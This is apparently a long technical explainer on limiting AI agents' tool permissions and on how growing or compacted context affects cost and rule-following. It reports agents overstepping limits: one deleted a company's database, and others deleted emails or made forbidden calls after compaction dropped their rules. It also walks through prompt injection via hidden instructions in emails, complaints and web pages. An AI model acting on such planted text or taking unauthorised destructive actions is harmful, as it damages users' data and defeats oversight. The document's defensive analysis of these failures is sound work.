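ToolPrivBench guarantees that every tool is sufficient, which makes the results easy to interpret but removes a judgment that real agents have to make. Outside the benchmark, a weaker tool may be unable to do the job, and then switching to a stronger one is correct. An agent that scored perfectly on ToolPrivBench could still be bad at telling whether a tool has failed temporarily or will never work.

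ToolPrivBench's instructions for generating scenarios also exclude errors such as "permission denied". The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a credential mismatch, which is closer to this excluded kind of error. A permission error directly indicates that the agent lacks authority. Models might respond by stopping or by looking for another way to get access, but neither study measured which they do.

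It is also not always clear which tool has less power. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be just enough for a task while neither includes everything the other allows. For example, one might let the refund agent read all of a single customer's records, while another might let it read a few columns for every customer. ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded ambiguous cases like this.

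The exact rates are also uncertain, though the effect of failures is better established. Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, where the original study had found 55.9 percent. They ran each condition once, with the tools in one order. Their privilege costs separated weaker from stronger tools perfectly in every scenario, which a company labelling its own tools might not manage. However, replacing 30 percent of the costs with random numbers left most of the effect in place on two small models. The Claude model they tested was older than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they used to draft the labels, so current models may well behave differently.

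### Checking each call outside the model

A model that makes the wrong choice 3 percent of the time will still make it 30 times in a thousand tasks. A policy check can stop the call itself. For the customer with the broken $40 kettle, a simplified policy might read:

```text
allow get_order     when order_id = "20417736"
allow issue_refund  when order_id = "20417736" and amount <= 40
allow send_email    when to = "customer@example.com"
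block everything else
```

The check runs between the model's reply and the tool:

1. The model returns a tool call with a name and arguments.
2. The harness compares the call with the rules before it runs anything.
3. If a rule allows the call, the harness runs the tool.
4. If no rule does, the harness returns an error with the reason, and the model can try another way.

A call to `run_sql` fails at this point, and so does a $400 refund. Under the same rules, the same call is always treated the same way, whatever text led the model to make it.

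Developers often have to add this check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three software kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default an agent with access to a tool is permitted to make any call to it.

The kettle policy suits only one task. An agent asked to update a colleague may need to send an email, but one asked to summarise emails doesn't. If both tasks have the same permissions, an instruction hidden in an email could get the summarising agent to send messages. OAuth, the common standard for giving an application access to someone's account, doesn't solve this on its own. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that OAuth permissions cover a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular transfer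 the user asked for.

The timing of permission decisions also matters. If a model writes the policy after reading a stranger's message, the stranger can influence the policy. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a coding agent predicts what the whole task will require before seeing any project files or tool results. Ordinary code turns this prediction into an upper limit on permissions, and any helper agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

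### Four ways to set the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy.

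Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical rules permits anything the other does not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval. If a hidden instruction in one of the emails causes the model to add permission to write to an outside address, the solver detects that the policy now permits more. Only 6 percent of the updates in the tests were expansions of this kind.

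**MiniScope.** Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the rules. MiniScope reads a service's documentation to find out which operations each OAuth permission opens. The agent submits a plan, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers it:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>v</sub>, so that at least one chosen permission covers every planned call.

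Here *x*<sub>v</sub> is 1 if the solver chooses permission *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the number of operations that *v* would allow. The problem needs a solver because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, an application can reach 24 of the 37 operations through more than one route in the permission hierarchy. The user approves any new permissions, and MiniScope keeps the account credentials away from the agent.

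When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to pick the permissions, the proprietary ones matched the solver's answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and most of their errors granted too much. This is a reason to be cautious about model-written policies, though the comparison depends on how the solver scores permissions. The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested permission to change and delete emails.

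*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent has at each step. Before deployment, it lists the agent's tools, runs them to confirm what they do, and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. Tools that only read data are low-risk by default. While the agent works, all low-risk tools stay available, but a high-risk tool becomes available only when the agent requests it. A second model then checks whether the call fits the task.

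When a request contains only high-risk calls, the filter lets them all through, so the decision depends on that second model. The model is not given the agent's reasoning, but it receives a progress summary based partly on tool results, so hostile text could in principle reach it.

**Conseca**, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), also has a language model write a policy for each task, which fixed code then enforces. The model receives only information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's request and the names of folders. It never reads the emails, which protects the policy from instructions hidden in them, but the model also can't determine in advance what a request like "do what my manager's email asks" will require.

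| System | Who sets the permissions | What the system checks | Measured security | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model; people can add fixed rules | Tool name and arguments | Successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on one benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another | Task success stayed close to that of an unprotected agent |
| MiniScope | A solver, using the service's documentation; the user approves | The operation, but not its arguments | No attack rate reported | 1 to 6 percent more delay, plus time for confirmations |
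| AgenTRIM | Risk labels, plus a model that judges high-risk calls | Tools available at each step, and whether high-risk calls fit the task | Fewer successful attacks than the benchmark's own defences allowed | Task success rose above that of an unprotected agent |
| Conseca | A language model that sees only trusted information | Tool name and arguments | Blocked a planted email instruction wherever it didn't fit the task | 12.0 of 20 tasks finished, against 14.0 with no policy |

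The figures don't support a ranking. Conseca's security test used a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it forwarded them only when the task was to act on urgent emails. A strict fixed policy that banned all changes also blocked the attack, but the agent finished none of the 20 tasks under it.

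Progent and AgenTRIM can be compared more directly, because both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in simulated emails, bank data and other material. Betser and colleagues report that Progent clearly made agents less useful, while Shi and colleagues report that it did not. They may disagree because Betser and colleagues took their figures for competing systems from published papers in January 2026, and the current version of the Progent paper is from May.

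In the test that produced Progent's 1.0 percent, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore prevented nothing, and the result shows how rarely GPT-4o wrote a policy that let an attack through. The first policy, without updates, had already reduced successful attacks to 2.5 percent. A stronger agent model also helps: with Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded without protection, and Progent lowered that to 0.5 percent.

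*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure wrongly refused tool calls, delay and the burden on users. These measurements would help a shop more than another attack rate would, because a refund agent that wrongly refuses one customer in ten creates work for the staff it was meant to help.

### When a person has to approve

Products already ask for approval at different points. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude shows the user each call to a custom tool, with its arguments, and waits for permission. Codex asks only about riskier actions, such as network access. A user who links Gmail to ChatGPT approves a set of permissions once, and later calls run without further approval.

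MiniScope offers a compromise modelled on phone apps. Users can allow a permission once, for the current session or always, or refuse it. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found users would have to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of them, depending on how cautious the users were. A simulated security-conscious user had to confirm about a quarter as often as with a system that asked about each operation separately. No real users took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would read the prompts.

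Progent's attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person carefully checked the first policy and every expansion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user can undo this protection by approving the wrong expansion or giving an ambiguous task.

Approval works best when requests are rare and the person can judge each one from what is on the screen. An employee can judge "Refund $140 for order 20421853, price paid $140", but a user who sees "Allow full access to your Gmail" can't tell which emails the agent will later read or delete. Besides refunds above $100, it would make sense for an employee to approve any change that widens the refund agent's policy. Looking up the customer's own order needs no approval.

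### When the permitted set is too wide

As before, let *F* be what the agent's tools will carry out and *C* what its credential allows. A policy adds a third set, *P*, the calls it permits, so calls through the harness must lie in *F* ∩ *C* ∩ *P*. If *P* contains more than the task needs, the check will approve harmful calls within *P* as reliably as useful ones.

Suppose the shop's policy permits any refund of up to $100. A customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and the agent refunds $99 on a stranger's order, which the policy allows. MiniScope has the same weakness because it doesn't separate calls that fall under the same permission. For example, an agent with permission to send a Slack message can usually send it to anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level deliberately, since asking users about every recipient could exhaust them.

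Finer rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. Progent can limit a message to one recipient, but Shi and colleagues leave attacks that stay within what the task requires out of scope. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a hostile web page might cause it to choose the attacker's kettle, and the policy would allow the purchase. Conseca checks each action separately, so it can approve one email after another until the agent has flooded someone's inbox.

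Excessive permissions are common in ordinary computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. In one vendor's analysis of cloud services, accounts used only 1 percent of the permissions they held. A team that copies its existing permissions into an agent's policy will probably copy the excess too.

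An attack-success rate can hide this because it measures how often attacks succeed, not how much damage they do. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* compared agents using a score that also reflects how sensitive the affected resource is and how hard it is to recover. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same 20 percent attack-success rate, but their damage scores differed by a factor of 89.

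A policy also has no effect on requests that bypass it. When Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program that relays an agent's calls to outside tools, it can't check calls to tools built into the agent. If the agent finds a usable credential and sends its own request, as happened at PocketOS, only *C* limits the damage. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) therefore recommends keeping unneeded credentials out of the agent's reach. MiniScope does this for the accounts it manages, but it can't protect a token left in a project file.

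## How a growing context raises cost and weakens control

A policy can block a bad refund, but it doesn't stop text from building up in the context while an agent works. The refund agent's harness adds to the context at every step and sends all of it to the model again. The shop pays for each resend, and a developer can estimate that cost from the design, but it takes experiments to find out whether the model also follows its rules less well as the context grows.

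### What accumulates

The context starts with the agent's instructions and tool schemas, then gains messages, tool results, the model's own text and errors from failed tool calls. A model retains nothing between calls, so if the answer at step 50 depends on an order the agent looked up at step 3, the harness has to resend the order details to the model.

Tool schemas can take up a lot of space in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave an agent 20 extra schemas for cloud-computing tools, averaging 482 tokens each. By the fifth turn, the average context was 12,623 tokens with the extra schemas and 2,639 without them. The model receives these schemas whether or not it uses the tools.

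### The cost formula

Let *P* be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the context (not, as before, the set of calls a policy permits), and let *d* be the number that each step adds. The first call sends *P* tokens, the second *P* + *d*, and call number *k* sends *P* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Over *n* steps the total input is

*nP* + *d*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *nP* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For the refund agent, *P* is 6,000 and *d* is 1,500. A run of 20 steps therefore uses 120,000 + 285,000 = 405,000 input tokens, and a run of 100 steps uses 600,000 + 7,425,000 = 8,025,000. The longer run has five times as many steps but uses almost twenty times as many tokens, because the second term grows with the square of *n*.

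The refund agent's growth rate is realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At steps where the context grew, it gained an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens and wrote 214.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs, with a harness that carried the full history forward unchanged. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary multi-message chat about code. Bai and colleagues call the input growth exponential, but if each step adds about the same amount, the total grows quadratically, as in the formula.

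### What prompt caching changes

For each token in a prompt, a model computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. With prompt caching, providers can store these values and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. They charge less for the reused part, often a tenth of the normal price.

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) estimates the cost of input in units of one fresh, full-price token:

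billed input = *N*<sub>fresh</sub> + 0.1 · *N*<sub>cached</sub> + *N*<sub>summary</sub>

The last term covers tokens sent to a model that summarises the history, which the refund agent doesn't use. In a run of 100 steps, the agent sends 154,500 new tokens and 7,870,500 repeated ones. If every repeated token comes from the cache, the shop pays the same as it would for 941,550 new tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the price Zhu and colleagues list for GPT-5.5, caching lowers the input cost from about $40 to $4.71.

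Even with full caching, the total cost grows quadratically with the number of steps. A 20-step run costs $0.36, and a run five times as long costs 13 times as much. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7 percent of input tokens came from the cache, yet rereading them made up 59.5 percent of the total cost. The text the models wrote made up 11.2 percent.

In a particle-physics project that used LLM agents, 97 percent of input tokens were cache reads, according to the resulting paper, *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026). At list prices the work cost about $18,000, compared with about $100,000 without caching.

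Caching depends on timing, because providers delete the stored values after a while. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses occurred while the agent waited for its user. The cache supplied 97.5 percent of the input after a tool result and 84.4 percent after a user's message. If a customer takes too long to answer the refund agent, the shop may have to pay full price for the whole history again.

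Prompt caching also depends on the beginning of the prompt staying the same. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) recommends keeping the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, stable throughout a session. It warns that summarising or removing old tool calls breaks the cache, so a shorter history can temporarily cost more per token.

### Why the bill is easy to miss

OWASP's 2026 list includes rising cost per turn under "unbounded consumption", which moved up from tenth place to sixth. In an illustration quoted by SC Media, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but many long sessions can cost hundreds of dollars.

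These figures are plausible examples, not measurements. At $5 per million tokens, they correspond to a context that starts at 200 tokens and grows by about 1,000 per turn. If the cost per turn rose evenly, a 100-turn session would cost about $25, and ten such sessions about $250. A developer who looks only at the size of each request would miss this cumulative cost, so the harness needs to keep a running total for the whole session.

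Models' advance estimates of their own token use are unreliable. Bai and colleagues had eight models predict how many tokens they would need. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to guess too low. Token use could differ as much as thirtyfold between runs of the same task. *TokenCast* (2026) instead updates a forecast while the agent is working. It accounts for both the number and length of the remaining calls, since the retained context can be billed again with each call.

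### Context rot

The content of tokens, which the cost formula leaves out, can affect how well the model works. Researchers call the loss of accuracy as the input grows "context rot". *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All were less accurate on the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points.

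Many models also made up more answers about things that did not appear in the documents when the input was longer. The rate rose from 3.4 to 12.4 percent for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7 to 53.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference between these two models was larger than the effect of length on either one.

Conflicting information in the context may do more harm than length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) describes 126,473 trials in which five small open models had to retrieve the value for a given key. Adding one statement that gave the same key a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The amount of attention the correct statement kept, meaning how heavily the model weighted it, explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss, while the number of surrounding tokens explained 2 to 8 percent.

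If this holds for larger models, old tool results are especially hazardous for agents. Suppose the refund agent looks up the kettle order at step 3 and reads "not refunded". It refunds the customer at step 6 and looks up the order again at step 8. The history now contains two values for the refund status, and the outdated one might do more harm than a thousand tokens of polite conversation.

The explanation is still in dispute. Serval, in the October 2026 study discussed below, cites earlier experiments in which accuracy fell even when the added material was only blank space. The five models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* have at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually run agents have.

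### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's history also contains its own mistakes. If a model completes each step correctly with a constant probability *p*, and one error ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>t</sup>. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is then about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this calculation and then shows that accuracy per step does not stay constant.

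One experiment tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

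Accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with an error-free history had to come from the length of the context, and any further decline as the share of errors rose had to come from the errors.

Both effects appeared. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 handled an error-free history of 100 turns almost perfectly, but became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a series of wrong answers with another.

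Earlier mistakes in the context did not make reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, less accurate. Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the harness removes their earlier reasoning, so they work on each turn afresh. For other models, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

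### Which part fails first

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) examined which parts of a long task fail. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. At each step it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps, and the sums stayed about as accurate as at the start. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent of steps in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. Some of these repeats came 150 or 300 records after the original, so the later part of the task was also harder.

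Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter was wrong in all 20 runs, while the sums were hardly affected. Adding a list of codes the model had already seen reduced errors in recognising repeats, but made the counter wrong every time. Extra context that helps with one part of a task can therefore make another part less accurate.

In another test, Serval changed the counter in the model's previous answer to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run. Such reminders are a possible fix for the effect Sinha and colleagues found, but they require a source outside the model that has the right value.

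If the refund agent's model keeps its own total of what a customer has received, it may copy a wrong figure from step to step. The harness can instead look up the total in the shop's database and place it in the context before each decision. Serval's experiment used one small model and an artificial task, so it shows that this kind of failure exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

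### Rules that fade

The refund agent received its rule about refunds above $100 in the conversation, and each new step adds text after it. Gamage's study uses 4,416 trials on 12 models to measure whether a model still follows such rules later in a conversation.

1. A user asks the agent to investigate a fault in a web application.
2. At the second turn, the agent reads a file with eight rules. Three require something, such as including an incident number in every response. Five forbid something, such as bullet points or the word "however".
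3. The user asks the agent to continue for a set number of turns.
4. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user requests a detailed report, and a program checks it against the rules.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. The other rules varied, as these compliance rates show, in percent:

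| Rule for Mistral Large 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No bullet points, with 20 extra schemas | 50 | 43 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The fall from 73 to 33 percent concerns a single prohibition in runs without the extra schemas. The ban on code blocks also weakened, but most of the others held. Qwen 3.5 showed a similar decline for bullet points, from 60 to 10 percent by turn 25, and Nemotron's results were erratic. Gemma 4 broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. For the other eight models, Gamage reports only overall failure rates.

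Models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 was supposed to end every response with an audit mark but did so less than half the time at every depth. The contrast between prohibitions and requirements is clear for some pairs of rules, but the study doesn't show that it holds generally.

Gamage mainly attributes the fading to the model paying less attention to the rules as more text follows them. A requirement to include the incident number might survive because each response that includes it gives the model another example to copy. A ban on bullet points gets no such reinforcement, and each response that breaks it gives the model bullet points to copy. The fading would then be partly a form of self-conditioning, and Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

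### What the padding controls show

The 20 extra schemas could affect a model through their length or their content. To separate these effects, Gamage ran a third version of the test with 20 schemas for monitoring tools, which had the same structure but no connection to cloud operations. These were slightly longer than the cloud schemas, so if length were the cause, they should do as much harm.

They had less effect. Content accounted for 62 percent of the schemas' effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of it on Llama 3.3 70B, which fits the finding that competing material matters more than length. But Gamage ran the control only on those two models, so it can't show what caused the decline in Mistral Large 3. Across the study, failures also rose with the number of tokens, and the runs with extra schemas had the most tokens, which makes the effects of content and length harder to separate.

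Prompt caching saves the provider from repeating a computation, but it does not prevent the text that follows the rules from weakening their effect on the model's output.

### Why monitoring can miss the failure

At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every response but used forbidden bullet points in 63 percent of them. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have missed these violations.

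Many checks confirm that something required is present, because that is easy to do. To catch a broken prohibition, a monitor has to look for the forbidden action itself. A refund log might contain a correct order number, amount and reason for every payment and still include a $140 refund that nobody approved. To find it, the monitor has to compare each refund above $100 with the record of approvals.

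Gamage argues that prohibitions such as "never reveal credentials" have the same form as the formatting rules and may fade in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. The two may differ because a model may have been trained not to reveal passwords, whereas a ban on bullet points is arbitrary. The agent also read the rules from a file during the conversation, so the results may not apply to rules in a system prompt. A check in the payment tool can enforce a limit like the one on refunds even if the model stops following the rule.

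### Remedies that leave the history intact

Developers can slow the growth of the context without shortening what the model has already seen. The formula gives the effect of each change on a 100-step run of the refund agent. The last column gives the equivalent number of full-price tokens if every repeated token within a context comes from the cache.

| Design | Total input tokens | Full-price equivalent |
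|---|---|---|
| No change | 8,025,000 | 942,000 |
| Half the instructions and schemas | 7,725,000 | 909,000 |
| Half as much text added per step | 4,312,500 | 503,000 |
| Five separate contexts of 20 steps each | 2,025,000 | 358,000 |
| A 50-token reminder at each step, not kept in the history | 8,030,000 | 947,000 |

Removing irrelevant tool schemas saves little money in a long run, because most of the input is history. The better reason to remove them is that they may distract the model. Changing the selection at every step can be expensive. If the schemas are at the start of the prompt, a change at step 50 makes the provider process the whole context again. For the refund agent, this would add as much cost as keeping 20 unused schemas in the cache for about 70 steps. Choosing the tools when the task begins is usually cheaper.

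A harness can reduce token use by saving long tool results to files. Suppose a tool returns a 10,000-token delivery log at step 5 of 100. If the harness appends the log to the history, it will resend it 95 times, for a total of 950,000 tokens. If it saves the log and gives the model a 200-token note with the file's name and a short extract, the total is 19,000 tokens. The model can then open the part it needs, but it may miss relevant parts that the extract leaves out, and whatever it reads is still added to the history.

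**Restated rules.** Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance falls below 50 percent, which means at least every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3 and every 7 for Qwen 3.5. A 50 percent threshold is lenient for a rule about money. The 7-turn interval is also too long for Qwen 3.5 with the extra schemas, where compliance with the bullet-point ban was already 10 percent at turn 5. The test didn't measure how well repetition works, because none of its three versions repeated the rules.

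When Serval repeated all the ledger's rules before every record, the model made errors in recognising repeated codes within 25 steps in all eight runs. The short reminder of the exact count worked much better. A harness might therefore do best to repeat one relevant rule just before the decision it governs, such as the approval limit before the agent issues a refund.

Giving each subtask its own context saves the most. One agent could check the order and another the delivery, each starting with a clean history and returning only its conclusion. Errors and outdated results from one subtask then stay out of the other's context. But each agent receives only what the others pass on, so if the first reports the wrong price, the second has no earlier tool result to compare it with.

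### How much newer models help

Some of these problems are already smaller in better models. The largest models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment handled 100 error-free turns, and earlier mistakes did not affect the reasoning models. Serval found that the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 recognised repeats more accurately than the 8-billion version. Gemma 4's near-perfect record shows that rules do not always fade, although Gamage does not know why they last in that model.

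Larger models do not necessarily perform better. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 12th to 17th place when the input grew to 128,000 tokens, behind several much smaller models. The behavioural experiments used either small open models or ones available by April 2026. Current models may do considerably better, especially if they reason before each action, but we can't tell from these studies how much better.

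A better model can change the numbers in the cost formula, though the formula stays the same. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same software faults. Using more tokens did not reliably bring more success. When the same agent attempted a task several times, its most expensive runs often involved repeatedly viewing and editing the same files. If a better model let the refund agent finish in 70 steps instead of 100, its total input would fall by about half.

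## What is lost when an agent's history is shortened

A harness can slow the growth of an agent's context, but once the history nears the limit of the model's context window, or costs too much to resend, the harness has to shorten it. The usual method is compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the older messages. Anything the summary omits, which can include a rule such as "refunds above $100 need approval", disappears from the model's input.

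### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation, describes a version that runs on the company's servers:

1. The server compares the number of input tokens with a trigger. The default is 150,000, and developers can lower it to 50,000.
2. When the input exceeds the trigger, the model writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The server drops every message before the summary. The system prompt stays, because it isn't part of the message history.
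4. The model continues from this fresh context.

The refund agent's context would pass 150,000 tokens at the 98th call. Refunding a kettle takes three or four calls, but a long dispute over several orders might take that many. If summarization were triggered at 50,000 tokens and each summary were 2,000 tokens long, a 100-step run would send about 2.9 million input tokens, including those sent in the calls that write the summaries, instead of 8 million.

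Anthropic's default compaction prompt tells the model to write a summary that will help it make progress on the task and to include "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention rules. A developer can supply a different prompt, which replaces the default completely. *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a 2026 survey of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, found that most request decisions and next steps.

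Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken $140 coffee machine, and the harness compacts the history before the agent pays. The summary might read:

```text
Order 20421853: coffee machine, $140, arrived broken. Photos confirm
the damage. Customer wants a refund, not a replacement.
Next step: refund $140 and email the customer.
```

A shortened history can be accurate and include everything the model needs to finish the task, but leave out a rule that requires approval. The agent may then break that rule in its next step.

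A summary can also weaken a rule without dropping it. "Refunds above $100 need approval" might become "check unusual refunds with staff", which would allow an ordinary $140 refund without approval. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) treats this weakening as a separate failure from losing the rule, because the summary still contains something that reads like a rule but permits more than the original.

Some harnesses keep part of the history word for word alongside the summary. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the agent's latest action with its result. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can also keep recent turns unchanged. Keeping recent turns doesn't preserve the $100 rule if it came early in the conversation.

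Developers can't read the summary in some products to see which rules it kept. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that people aren't meant to interpret. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes OpenAI documentation saying that all of the user's earlier messages are kept word for word. The current documentation says only that the new context can include items from the old one. A developer using this service would have to test whether the agent still follows its rules after compaction.

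### Other ways to shorten a history

A harness can also remove text without asking a model to summarise it. The methods differ in what they do to a rule from early in the conversation:

| Method | What leaves the context | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Older messages | It survives if the summary includes it |
| Clearing old tool results | The output of earlier tool calls | It survives in a user's message, but not in a file the agent read |
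| Writing history to disk | Older messages or tool results | It survives on disk, but the model has to look for it |
| Keeping only recent turns | Everything older | It disappears |

Anthropic's context-editing feature clears the oldest tool results first and leaves a placeholder in place of each. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on software bugs in which placeholders worked as well as summaries and cost less. The paper suggests that agents lose rules because a model rewrites the history, not because the history gets shorter.

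The experiment doesn't settle that because, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), both methods kept the original task prompt and so couldn't lose the rules in it. Keeping only recent turns removes old rules even though it rewrites nothing. The important question is whether the harness keeps the message containing the rule intact.

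Saving the history to disk keeps it recoverable, but may not help the agent. Haystack, an agent toolkit from deepset, can move old tool results into a separate store. Salle and colleagues saved a full copy of the context before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and one model did worse. A saved copy also does little to protect a rule, because a model that no longer has the rule in its context has little reason to search for it.

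Developers can combine these methods, and Microsoft's *Compaction* recommends starting with the gentlest. Its example first collapses old tool results, then summarises older messages, then keeps only the last four user turns, and finally drops the oldest messages if the context is still too long. Microsoft's framework preserves system messages throughout.

### How often summaries lose instructions

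*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to suggest emails to delete. The user told it "don't act until I tell you to", as in a reported incident where an agent deleted a user's emails. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8 percent). When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

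Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, CONPACT, which an earlier version of the paper called COMPINT. They inserted instructions into long conversations, compacted the conversations, and had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the instruction. On average, 17 percent of the instructions survived. Keeping just the five most recent turns preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting.

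Instructions survived more often in shorter conversations and when they came near the end. Emphasis also helped; in one setup, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 9.1 to 22.0 percent.

Many of the test conversations were made by joining several others, so the inserted instruction often had little to do with the surrounding text. That may have made it easier to omit. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 instructions that software users had written in real problem reports, and no compaction method preserved more than 28.6 percent of those.

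### When a lost rule leads to a forbidden action

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then does something the rule would have prevented. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this happens, in simulated sessions with three parts:

1. A message gives the agent a rule.
2. A series of ordinary tasks fills the context.
3. A request asks for something the rule forbids, and supplies all the information the agent needs to do it.

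The agent replies with a tool call. A program checks whether the call would break the rule, but never runs it.

Five of the nine tasks involve an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on emails outside the company. The other four involve safety norms that models often follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times on each of seven models under each of seven conditions, or 1,323 episodes in total.

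No model broke the rule while it was visible in the context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of episodes. When they had never received the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47 percent. The rate after compaction varied widely by model: 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4 percent for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each model's rate comes from only 27 episodes.

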